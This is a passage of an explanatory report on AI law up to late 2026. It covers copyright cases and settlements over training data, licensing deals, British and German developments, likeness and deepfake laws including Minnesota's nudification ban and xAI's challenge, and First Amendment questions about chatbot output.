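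The ruling pleased groups that represent copyright owners, such as the Copyright Alliance (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour broad fair use, objects mainly to the court's protection of Westlaw's headnotes rather than to its ruling on AI (*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). Under a rule called merger, copyright does not protect a sentence when there are only a few ways to express its idea, and the group thinks many headnotes fall under that rule. The judges replied that Westlaw's editors had chosen which points to cover and how much background to give. If the critics are right, the court's mistake would make it riskier to reuse summaries of public documents, with or without AI.

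The decision binds federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands. Most of the big cases are in California and New York, where judges can choose whether to follow it. But copyright owners can usually sue OpenAI, Anthropic and many other technology companies in Delaware, where those companies are incorporated, though a judge may move the case elsewhere. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other AI litigants to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately. ROSS has until late December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, unless it seeks a rehearing first, but it closed in 2021 and may not want to pay for that.

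### The Bartz settlement

Anthropic won on training in *Bartz* but still faced a trial over the pirated copies. In July 2025, Judge Alsup let the three authors represent all copyright owners in the same position. The Copyright Act allows a jury to award between $750 and $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, regardless of the owner's actual losses. For the 482,000 or so books eventually covered by the case, damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to settle within weeks of Alsup's ruling.

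The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and authors or publishers had filed claims for 91% of the books. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of a US copyright case. The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

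The $3,000 is four times the statutory minimum and 2% of the maximum. Individual writers receive less than that, because the lawyers take their fees from the fund and authors usually share the rest with a publisher. Many writers get nothing, because the settlement covers only books that their owners had registered with the US Copyright Office in time, which excludes a lot of self-published and foreign work.

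Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files. In return, the owners gave up their claims over its past conduct, but they kept any claims over Claude's output or future training and did not grant Anthropic a licence. Neither side appealed, so Alsup's view that training is fair use remains one trial judge's opinion and does not bind other judges.

The agreement gave those who might have lobbied Congress less reason to do so. A verdict of tens of billions of dollars could have bankrupted Anthropic, a leading American AI company, and its investors would have had a strong reason to demand a change in the law. Instead, Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, which it could afford. It had announced $13 billion of new investment three days before the settlement amount became public.

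### Whether money is ending the fight

Some lawsuits have ended in business deals. Universal Music settled with the AI song generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Udio's rival Suno a month later. Both settlements included music licenses. Other copyright owners sold access to their work without suing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp, the newspaper's parent company, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The *New York Times* agreed in 2025 to license its journalism to Amazon while continuing to sue OpenAI and Microsoft.

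These deals favour owners of large catalogues, who can afford to sue and can offer a developer many works in one transaction. An individual novelist can do neither. In 2024, HarperCollins offered some of its authors a share of a $5,000 fee per book, and those who accepted relied on the publisher to bargain for them. Most visual artists have no publisher to do this.

The number of new suits is not falling, which suggests that money is not resolving the conflict. In December 2025 John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, and other writers sued six AI companies outside the *Bartz* settlement, complaining that it paid only about 2% of the maximum the law allows. Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic on 19 October 2026, according to Mills, alleging that it had scraped their sites and bypassed technical barriers meant to keep it out. The claim about the barriers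 may be harder to defend against than a claim about training, because courts have often held that fair use is no defence to breaking a digital lock.

The *Bartz* settlement may have encouraged some of this by showing that suing could bring in substantial money. But plaintiffs increasingly argue about how a company got its data and how much it should pay, which are disputes that money can settle. Few ask a court to shut the models down permanently. Another round of settlements is therefore likely.

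Licences may make publishers less keen to campaign for stricter law, but they also give publishers a strong reason to oppose a bill that would make training free, because AI companies would then stop renewing their licences.

### Why large companies might accept the cost

AI developers would generally prefer to train for free, but the largest may not much mind having to pay, because a library of books costs the same however many customers a company has. If a licence to 500,000 books cost $1.5 billion, the size of the *Bartz* payment, a company with 100 million paying subscribers would spend $15 per subscriber. A new company with a million subscribers would spend $1,500 per subscriber, which would be impossible to recover. Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for cases like this, where a firm can gain from an expense that hurts its competitors more than itself.

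The biggest companies have other advantages. Google owns YouTube and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, so they can train on material that users have already let them use. They can also offer publishers benefits besides money, such as prominence in search results. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, are in the worst position because many of their users pay them nothing.

Litigation costs also favor established companies, which can wait years for a ruling. ROSS shut down in 2021, blaming the expense of the lawsuit, five years before the appeals court ruled. Thomson Reuters was the incumbent in its market, and the ruling protects a search product it trained on the same headnotes.

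The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a similar argument to the Copyright Office in 2023, warning that copyright liability for training would badly hamper AI development. The firm has a financial interest in the issue because it invests in start-ups, and its founders are the main donors to Leading the Future, the larger of the two AI political networks in the 2026 midterms. If a costly ruling leads the industry to lobby Congress, investors and smaller developers will probably push hardest.

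Alsup's ruling offers developers a cheaper alternative to licensing. If scanning a lawfully bought book and training on it is fair use, a developer needs no licence. Half a million second-hand books at $10 each would cost $5 million, plus the cost of scanning. A well-funded start-up could afford that, and incumbents would lose much of their advantage. But this is safe only if other courts accept Alsup's reasoning. Under Chhabria's, an author who proved market dilution could win even against a company that had bought every copy.

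### What Washington has done

The federal government has sent mixed signals. In May 2025 the Copyright Office published a draft report concluding that some training is fair use and some is not. The report cast doubt on fair use claims by companies that copy large amounts of creative work, especially from pirate sites, to make products that compete with it. It also accepted the idea of market dilution before Chhabria did. A day later, the White House dismissed the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, who sued to keep her job. Her supporters suspected that the report was the reason, but the administration had also just dismissed her boss, the Librarian of Congress, so the timing is weak evidence of a connection.

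President Trump said in July 2025 that an AI programme could not succeed if it had to pay for every article and book it learned from. The White House was more cautious in its March 2026 legislative recommendations. It said the administration believed that training does not break copyright law, but it acknowledged the contrary arguments and asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. It also suggested that Congress might let copyright owners bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking competition law, which would make licensing easier.

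OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the United States would lose the AI race to China if Chinese companies could train on everything and American ones could not. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that ROSS made a similar argument in court. It told the judges that a finding of fair use was "paramount" to national security, and cited Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as proof of how much the government relies on AI. ROSS later pointed to a Justice Department statement, which Thomson Reuters said did not support the fair-use defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The national security argument was an odd fit for a defunct legal search engine, and it did not win ROSS the case. Legislators might find it more persuasive than judges.

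The best-known bills in Congress favour copyright owners. Three weeks after the June 2025 rulings, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, held a hearing on the use of pirated books. A few days later, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would let people sue companies that train on their copyrighted work without consent, in effect reversing *Bartz* on training. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the rulings, but Hawley had been attacking technology companies for years, and he focused on the piracy, which Alsup had also condemned. Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act would let copyright owners obtain records of what a company trained on. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, put a clause declaring that unauthorised training is not fair use into a draft bill that would also displace state AI laws. Congress has not passed any of these bills.

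The prediction that Congress will rescue developers has not been tested, because they have not yet needed rescuing. The Third Circuit ruled against a company that no longer had a business to save, and by early December only two months had passed since the ruling. A fair test would need a ruling in California or New York that training a large generative model infringes copyright. The pressure on Congress would be greatest if a judge also allowed statutory damages across millions of works or ordered the model itself destroyed as an infringing copy.

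Even then the companies could settle faster than Congress could act. Film studios, record companies and unions, which have influence in both parties, would also oppose the developers. Earlier fights over new copying technology suggest that Congress might give something to each side.

In 1908 the Supreme Court held that the paper rolls in player pianos did not infringe the copyright in the music, because nobody could read them as sheet music. Congress reversed the ruling a year later. It gave composers control over such copies, but once a composer had allowed one company to make a roll, any other company could do so for two cents a copy. Legislators worried that one manufacturer, the Aeolian Company, would control the market because it had signed exclusive contracts with dozens of music publishers. The fear that only the richest AI companies will be able to afford licences is similar. Congress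 made a similar compromise in the Copyright Act of 1976, after the Court had twice let cable companies carry broadcast programmes without paying. The act made cable companies pay, but at rates set by law, and the copyright owners could not refuse.

The Court ruled against film studios in its 1984 decision on home video recorders, and the studios asked Congress for a royalty on machines and blank tapes. This time Congress did not pass one, and the studios later earned large sums from selling and renting videos. All three cases began with a defeat for copyright owners, so they are a poor guide to what Congress would do if AI developers lost. But they show that a compulsory licence, with a price fixed by law, is a familiar way to settle these disputes. Such a licence would suit small developers better than private deals, but many artists would object to losing the right to refuse.

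### Britain and Germany

The British government tried to help developers without waiting for a court to rule against them. In December 2024 it proposed letting companies train on copyrighted work for commercial purposes unless the owner opted out. A few months later, more than a thousand musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, protested by releasing an album of recordings of empty studios. Paul McCartney and Elton John joined the campaign. In the House of Lords, the film director Beeban Kidron led an effort to make AI companies disclose what they had trained on, and the Lords repeatedly defeated the government before giving way in June 2025. The resulting act had no disclosure rule but required ministers to publish a report on copyright and AI within nine months.

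The consultation drew about 11,500 responses. Among people who answered through the online form, 88% wanted companies to be required to get a licence in every case and 3% supported the government's preferred plan. Campaigners had encouraged people to respond, so those figures reflect the campaigns more than public opinion. The responses still mattered, and by the time the report appeared in March 2026, the government no longer had a preferred option. Ministers had also abandoned an earlier plan in 2023, for an exception with no opt-out.

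The British artists were responding to a policy proposal rather than a court ruling, but their campaign shows what a rescue bill might face in Washington. A ruling about training data is hard to explain, while the government's plan to change the law gave famous people a simple message and a deadline. Bills are also easier to defeat than to pass. The artists stopped the exception but did not get the disclosure rule they wanted.

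British judges have said little about training itself. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, in London, but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected the rest of the copyright case, holding that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store copies of Getty's pictures. Developers could avoid even a strict British law on training by training abroad and selling the finished model in Britain.

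A week later a court in Munich reached nearly the opposite conclusion about OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers, had shown that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in answer to simple requests. The judges decided that the lyrics were too long for this to be a coincidence, so the model must contain them in some form, and they counted that as copying. EU law lets companies copy works to analyse them unless the owner has opted out. The court held that this exception covers the preparation of training data, but not a model that has memorised the songs. It also held OpenAI responsible for the output, rather than the user.

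The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and it concerned memorised lyrics, so it might not apply to a model that learned from songs but could not repeat them. GEMA sued to make AI companies take its licence seriously, not to stop OpenAI from using the songs. The licence, published in 2024, asked for 30% of a company's net revenue from the service. German legislators could not exempt OpenAI from the ruling on their own, because the copyright exception comes from an EU directive. Changing the directive would need the agreement of the European Parliament and most national governments, and France's film and music industries lobby hard on copyright.

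## Likeness and voice: laws against digital copies of people

Copyright protects a recording of a song, but it doesn't stop anyone from imitating the singer. American law fills part of that gap with likeness rights, which come almost entirely from the states. A legislature created one of the oldest in response to an unpopular court ruling.

### From flour posters to voice clones

Around 1900 a flour company put a portrait of Abigail Roberson, a teenager from Rochester, New York, on some 25,000 advertising posters without asking her. She sued, and in 1902 the state's highest court ruled against her by four votes to three because it found no right to privacy in the common law. The press attacked the decision so fiercely that one of the judges defended it in a law journal. A year later the legislature made it illegal to use someone's name or picture in advertising or trade without written consent.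 As with the Prodigy judgment, an ordinary statute was enough to override the ruling, and nobody with much influence defended the old rule.

In California, protection against voice imitation came from judges. Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial, but her agent refused. The agency, which had a licence for the song, then hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. California's likeness statute covered only a person's actual voice, but in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was wrong under the state's common law. A jury awarded Midler $400,000.

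Software can now imitate a particular person's voice. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors said they had recorded scripts on Fiverr, a website for freelance work, for anonymous clients who promised the recordings were only for research or testing. They later found Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices, offering copies of their voices under invented names. In July 2025 a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed most of their copyright claims, since copyright in a recording does not prevent someone from making a new one that sounds the same. He let them continue under New York's 1903 likeness statute, which legislators had since extended to cover voices.

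These older rights work best when someone uses a person's identity to sell something. A girl whose classmate makes a fake nude of her has usually lost no sales, and the classmate is not advertising anything. She may have other claims against him if she can find out who he is, but he is unlikely to have much money. The traditional law also does little to address the company whose software made the picture.

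### Tennessee and Congress

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security) passed unanimously in March 2024 with the music industry's support. It protects everyone's voice, famous or not, including simulations of it, and lets record companies sue on behalf of their artists. It also makes a company liable for supplying software whose main purpose is to copy people's voices or likenesses without permission. That rule would probably not cover a general image or voice generator, because most people use it for other things.

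Congress dealt with sexual images first. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, after the House had passed it by 409 to 2. The act makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or computer-made. The penalty is up to two years in prison, or up to three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Making a fake and keeping it is not an offence under the act, nor is supplying the tool used to make it.

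The NO FAKES bill would create a federal right over digital copies of a person's voice and face, lasting for life and up to 70 years after death. Senators from both parties introduced it in 2024 and again in April 2025, with support from the actors' union, record companies, YouTube and OpenAI. Platforms would have to take down unauthorised copies on request. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that cautious platforms would remove lawful satire too. The bill would override many newer state laws on digital copies, but not those on sexually explicit copies. Congress has not passed it, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

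| | Who is liable | Must they know? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELVIS Act | People who use a voice or likeness without consent; makers of tools built mainly for that | Users must; for toolmakers, the tool's main purpose decides | In force |
| Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images; platforms that ignore a request | Yes | In force |
| NO FAKES bill | People who publish copies; makers of tools built mainly for that | Yes | Not passed |
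| Minnesota's ban | Any service that lets users make realistic fake nudes | No | Suspended during xAI's appeal |

### Minnesota goes after the tools

Since 2023, Minnesota has punished people who share sexual deepfakes. In February 2026, three women told a state House committee that this was not enough. A man they knew and trusted had used AI to make pornography of them and dozens of other women. One said he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and done the same to more than 80 others. Another missed two months of work and went into debt. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts their testimony at length to explain why legislators chose to target the software.

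They also had a recent example from the previous winter, when xAI released an image-editing feature for its chatbot Grok on X, Elon Musk's social network. RAINN, which runs the National Sexual Assault Hotline, gave the legislators an estimate that users had made 3 million photorealistic sexualised images with the feature in 11 days, about 23,000 of them apparently of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had produced the estimate from a sample, and it counted images of people in underwear and swimwear as well as nudes. Even so, a small fraction of that total would mean a very large number of victims.

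Minnesota's ban on AI nudification passed the House by 132 to 1 and the Senate by 65 to 0, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk’s challenge of Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May. It applies to any website, app or other service that lets a user "nudify" a picture. Nudifying means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part that the original did not, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part belongs to an identifiable individual. Software that depends on the user's own skill, such as ordinary photo editing software, is exempt. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each violation, and victims can sue for damages.

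xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect on 1 August.

### Strict liability and overbreadth

The company's most serious complaint is that the ban imposes strict liability, so a company can owe the penalty even if it did not know about the image and was not careless. Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Minnesota, explained in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) that even a company working hard to prevent misuse can face the fine. A thousand violations could cost $500 million, so a cautious company might withdraw its image tool from the state, which would also stop users there from making lawful images with it.

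The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a Los Angeles rule that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The justices reasoned that a bookseller would then sell only books he had read, and the public would lose access to legal ones. The comparison helps xAI, but the Los Angeles rule carried criminal penalties, while Minnesota's fines are civil. Grok also makes the picture itself, while a bookseller sells books that other people wrote.

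Minnesota's lawyers reply that xAI cannot plead ignorance. The company reported suspending more than 50,000 accounts in 2026 and sending more than 70,000 reports to the national clearing house for missing and exploited children. It has also admitted that it can switch off the feature that makes these images without disabling the rest. This is a good argument against xAI, but it would be a poor one against a small developer that had released a general image model and could not see how people used it.

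That weakness may not matter at this stage because xAI asked the court to throw out the whole ban, not only as Minnesota might apply it to Grok. It therefore has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. A state can plainly forbid fake sexual images of real children, and Minnesota's lawyers say that xAI has set a handful of unusual examples against an enormous quantity of abuse.

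One of those examples is an AI picture of the Illinois governor, J.B. Pritzker, and the former New Jersey governor Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, as Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* reports. xAI argues that the ban covers shirtless men and people in swimwear, because its definition of an intimate part includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. The state's lawyers reply that the ban exempts parody entirely, because no reasonable person would take a parody for the truth. They also say that somebody who wants a satirical picture of a shirtless politician can make one in Photoshop, an argument they wouldn't need if the exemption already covered such pictures.

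They handle swimwear better. A swimmer photographed in trunks chose to appear that way, unlike a fully clothed person whom software has put into trunks. On this view, the injury is the loss of that choice, regardless of how much skin the picture shows.

Minnesota's ban is harder to defend when the person in the picture consented to it. The state's lawyers argue that adults who want a nude photograph can simply take one. They compare this to a 2024 appeals court decision about software that breaks DVD copy protection, in which the judges noted that a teacher who wanted to show a clip could use the fast-forward button. The comparison shows that consenting adults lose little, but not what Minnesota gains by fining a company when nobody has been hurt. The state had a better argument in material supplied by RAINN, which cited a study finding that fewer than half of "nudify" apps even ask about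 consent. Software can't easily check the answer, and an exception that anyone could use by ticking a box would not protect many people.

The two sides also disagree about whether milder laws would be enough. xAI points to the Take It Down Act and Minnesota's own law against sharing fakes. The state's lawyers compare these to putting out buckets instead of fixing the leak. According to RAINN's evidence, more than half of victims do not know who made the images, and someone who has never seen the picture cannot ask a platform to remove it.

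Kosseff thought xAI had strong arguments, though he stressed how unsettled the law was. The state has a much stronger case for the ban's purpose than for its details. Strict liability and the lack of a consent exception look like the weakest parts, and legislators could change either in a few lines.

### One sentence from the Eighth Circuit

Judge Donovan Frank refused twice to suspend the ban, on 31 July and again on 4 September. The second time, he wrote that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State," according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). He also held the company's three-month delay against it. Opponents of Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which was due to take effect the same day as the nudification ban, had started suing in May, early enough for a judge to rule before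 August. Frank left the constitutional questions for later. The state had already asked him to dismiss the case, which would have required him to answer them.

Between the two rulings, the US Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*, the department took no side on whether Frank should suspend the ban but argued that it goes further than federal law. The department also complained about a patchwork of state AI rules, which is the industry's argument for a single national law.

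On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, granted xAI's request in one sentence without giving a reason (Carmenaty, 2026, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*). The judges presumably thought that xAI was likely to win and would suffer real harm while it waited. Earlier in the year the same court had ruled that people who bring free-speech cases must still prove irreparable harm separately, which should have made the order harder to get. Nobody outside the court can tell whether the judges objected to strict liability, the missing consent exception, the list of body parts or the whole idea of regulating the tool.

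It is also unclear how much of the ban is still in effect, although news reports described the law as blocked. xAI had asked Frank to bar enforcement "against xAI," according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) in July, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told federal judges not to issue orders broader than the winning party needs. Minnesota may therefore still be able to enforce the ban against the many smaller apps that only undress people. Those apps have less money than xAI and would have more trouble persuading a judge that they were defending satire.

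The ban had some effect before the order came. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reports that xAI had changed what Grok offered in Minnesota by September.

No later ruling has replaced the October order, and the appeal was still under review in early November. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) wrote that the appeal might settle what an AI company has to know before a state can hold it liable.

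### Election deepfakes in California and Minnesota

California's experience with political deepfakes suggests that a knowledge requirement alone would not save a law like Minnesota's. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law against knowingly spreading deceptive fakes of candidates around elections, and another requiring large platforms to remove or label them. Newsom had complained about a mock campaign ad in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice insulted her. The ad's maker, Christopher Kohls, sued almost immediately.

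A federal judge suspended most of the first law within weeks, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel," and struck it down in August 2025 under the First Amendment. The same month he threw out the platform law because it conflicted with Section 230. Congress could allow a law like the platform law by amending Section 230. The first law would have to be much narrower to survive, because it restricted speech about candidates, which the courts protect more strongly than almost anything else. Kosseff thinks Minnesota has a better case than California did, because fake nudes are much easier to regulate than political speech.

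Minnesota has its own election deepfake law, passed in 2023 and still in force. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), it punishes people who share a deepfake within 90 days before an election, if they know or should know that it is fake and the person shown has not consented. Kohls and a Republican state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend the law, partly because Franson had waited 16 months after it passed to request a suspension, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional. In March the Liberty Justice Center (2026), a libertarian law firm, joined the effort to have the full court rehear the case.

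Minnesota's legislature included a knowledge test and a consent test in its election law but left both out of the nudification ban it passed three years later. If the courts find the newer law too broad, legislators already have the wording for a narrower one.

Neither of the California rulings led to anything like the campaign that followed Iowa's marriage decision. A law against political fakes mainly protects candidates and voters in general, who are not very sympathetic victims. The women who testified in Minnesota are more sympathetic, so the ban there is a better test of how the public reacts when a court blocks a popular law.

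### After a court blocks a popular law

The October order has drawn very little backlash so far. After it was issued, a spokesperson for the attorney general's office told the Minneapolis television station WCCO that the office "respectfully but strongly" disagreed and would go on defending the law. The angriest public statement had come more than two months earlier, when xAI sued. Jess Hanson, the ban's author in the House, called the suit "absolutely disgusting" and attacked Musk, billionaires and technology companies, but not the courts, which had not yet ruled.

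The form a backlash takes may depend on whom people blame. Vander Plaats's supporters in Iowa were angry with named judges who had signed a long opinion and were about to face the voters. The Eighth Circuit's judges serve for life, and they wrote one sentence that most people will never hear about. Musk is one of the best-known people in the world, and an angry parent will think of him far more readily than a panel of appeals judges. Opposition that might have become an attack on the court could therefore turn into a demand for stricter rules on AI companies.

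Two months is a short time to judge by, and legislative calendars explain some of the quiet. Minnesota's legislature had adjourned in May and does not meet again until January 2027. Most other state legislatures also finish by early summer, so states considering a similar ban have had little chance to show whether the order deterred them. The near-unanimous vote is also evidence about legislators, not about how much voters care. Campaigning on the issue after a temporary, unexplained order takes more commitment than voting to ban the making of fake nudes of children.

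The legislature would most likely respond by redrafting the ban more narrowly. When the Supreme Court set aside the death penalty in *Furman*, state legislators could work from the justices' opinions. Minnesota has only xAI's complaint, from which it could draw three amendments: an exception for consent, a shorter list of body parts, and no penalty for a company that neither knew about the abuse nor ignored it. Adding all three might win the case, but it might also make the ban much weaker, since a company could avoid learning what its users do. A compromise would be to treat a company as knowing once somebody has warned it. A 2025 California law on deepfake pornography sites does something similar, since firms can become liable if they keep supplying such a site after receiving evidence of what it does. Another compromise would excuse a company that had tested its safeguards and could show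 that they worked, which would bring the ban close to a safety rule.

Legislators may prefer to wait. A redraft in January would suggest that they expected to lose, and it might leave the appeals court with nothing to decide. If the state wins, the original ban returns with no exceptions. The year in which a redraft is predicted should therefore be counted from a reasoned ruling against the ban, not from the October order. If such a ruling objects only to the ban's breadth, and no state, including Minnesota, passes a narrower version within about a year, the prediction will have failed in a case where it should have been likely to hold.

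Congress could act as well. In January 2026, during the outcry over Grok, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make and share sexual deepfakes. Like the Take It Down Act, the bill targets users of the tools. A federal ban on the tools themselves would face the same First Amendment objections as Minnesota's, and the Justice Department's intervention suggests that the Trump administration would be unlikely to propose one. The administration could more easily use the case to argue for replacing state AI laws with a single federal one, which could leave people with less protection than they had before the dispute.

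Britain has no equivalent obstacle, because its courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. The government announced in December 2025 that it would outlaw the making and supply of nudification tools. If it does, xAI may have to build a version of Grok that satisfies the ban, which would make it harder for the company to argue in Minnesota that compliance is impossible.

The mood in Minnesota could still change quickly if someone used Grok to make fake nudes of a girl there while the order was in force. Her family could name the tool, the date and the court that had allowed it, which would give any campaign the vivid local example of harm it now lacks.

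## Free-speech rulings and laws on AI

xAI's suit against Minnesota is one of several in which a company has used the First Amendment against a government that wanted some control over its AI. Most of the rulings so far have come early in a case, and they have gone both ways. Much has depended on who was speaking, and on whether the government wanted to stop the speech, require it or punish somebody for it.

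### Whose speech is at stake

Developers have a right to publish their own opinions about AI, but they also claim that a model is itself a form of expression because people chose its training data and wrote the instructions it follows. xAI called developing a model an "expressive act" in a suit against Colorado, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The best support for this claim is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court compared a social network that selects and ranks posts to a newspaper editor. But the Court did not decide whether this comparison applies to feeds that only follow users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decisions to an AI tool.

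Users speak too. California's law against election deepfakes restricted what Christopher Kohls could post, whoever had made the software.

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The justices relied on the readers' rights because the publishers were foreign governments, whose own claim to free-speech rights was doubtful. A chatbot's user could likewise claim a right to read its output, even if nobody had a speaker's right in it.

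Nobody in these cases has claimed a right for the AI system itself. A model is not a legal person and cannot sue, and a company defending its product can rely on its own rights or its customers'. According to midwesterncitizen's online essay *When Chatbots Talk*, the family's lawyers in *Garcia* cited a 1983 appeals case about Blackie, a cat whose owners collected money from passers-by who heard him talk and objected to buying a business licence. The judges refused to consider whether the city had violated Blackie's freedom of speech, because a cat is not a person and his owners had no need to assert the right for him anyway.

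### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Character Technologies asked the judge in *Garcia* to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment bars suits over harmful words in any medium. Courts had rejected similar suits before, including one by parents who blamed their son's suicide on an Ozzy Osbourne song. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead. According to Courthouse News, she objected that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An LLM, or large language model, writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next.) Conway thought the company had to show that a chatbot resembles books or video games in the respects that earn them protection, not just in some respects. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage.

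Conway did accept that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. Yet she doubted that the chatbots' output was speech at all. These positions are hard to reconcile unless she was waiting for evidence. She also allowed the product-liability claims only where they concerned defects in the app, not ideas expressed in it.

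Conway's ruling does not bind any other judge. A defendant has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) explains, and the settlement ended the case before a higher court could review it. FIRE, a free-speech group that supported the company's argument, thinks Conway gave the First Amendment only a cursory look.

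One argument for protecting AI outputs as speech is their value to readers, since an explanation of the tax code is equally useful whether a person or a model wrote it. If outputs were not speech at all, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise the governor and defend the ban as ordinary business regulation. FIRE also points to the long tradition of extending protection to new media. The Supreme Court did so for video games in 2011, when it struck down California's ban on selling violent ones to children. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls Conway's answer surprising and unfortunate.

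On the other side, free-speech law usually assumes that somebody is trying to communicate something. A developer does not know what its model will write in a given conversation, and it usually warns users not to rely on the result. It would be odd to let the company claim the words as its own message in a free-speech argument and then disown them when someone sues for negligence. Many outputs also carry out actions. An AI agent that steals money or breaks into a network does so by producing text, but that does not make the theft an expression of opinion.

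There is also a practical worry that chatbot companies could win lawsuits over dangerous advice, as publishers usually do. In 1991 an appeals court rejected a suit by two people who had needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom guide. The judges did not want to make publishers check every fact in every book. But a chatbot company has much more control over its product than a publisher has over an author's research, and a chatbot can keep adjusting its advice to one vulnerable person for months.

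The audience's right to hear speech seems to be the soundest basis for protecting AI outputs, though it would protect less than developers want. It gives good grounds for challenging a state that tries to decide which ideas people may hear, but little reason to reject a rule that a company must check whether its product encourages children to harm themselves. Calling the output speech would not settle a case, because states can punish fraud, defamation, threats and incitement even though they consist of words. The outcome depends much more on how demanding a test the judge applies.

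### The four levels of scrutiny

| Test | When judges use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational-basis review | The law regulates business conduct, with little effect on speech | A rational link to a legitimate aim |
| *Zauderer* | The law requires a factual, uncontroversial statement in commerce | A reasonable relation to its interest, without undue burden |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | The law affects other commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
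| Strict scrutiny | The law depends on the content of other speech, or dictates it | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |

Laws usually pass the first two tests and rarely pass the last, strict scrutiny. Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech by singling out a subject or a message, and these can include laws that don't seem to do so. To protect children's mental health, California required social networks to hide the number of likes on posts from them by default. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, treated this as a rule about content. It applied strict scrutiny and blocked the rule because California had less restrictive ways to protect children. A rule requiring chatbots to hide a feature from teenagers could face the same objection.

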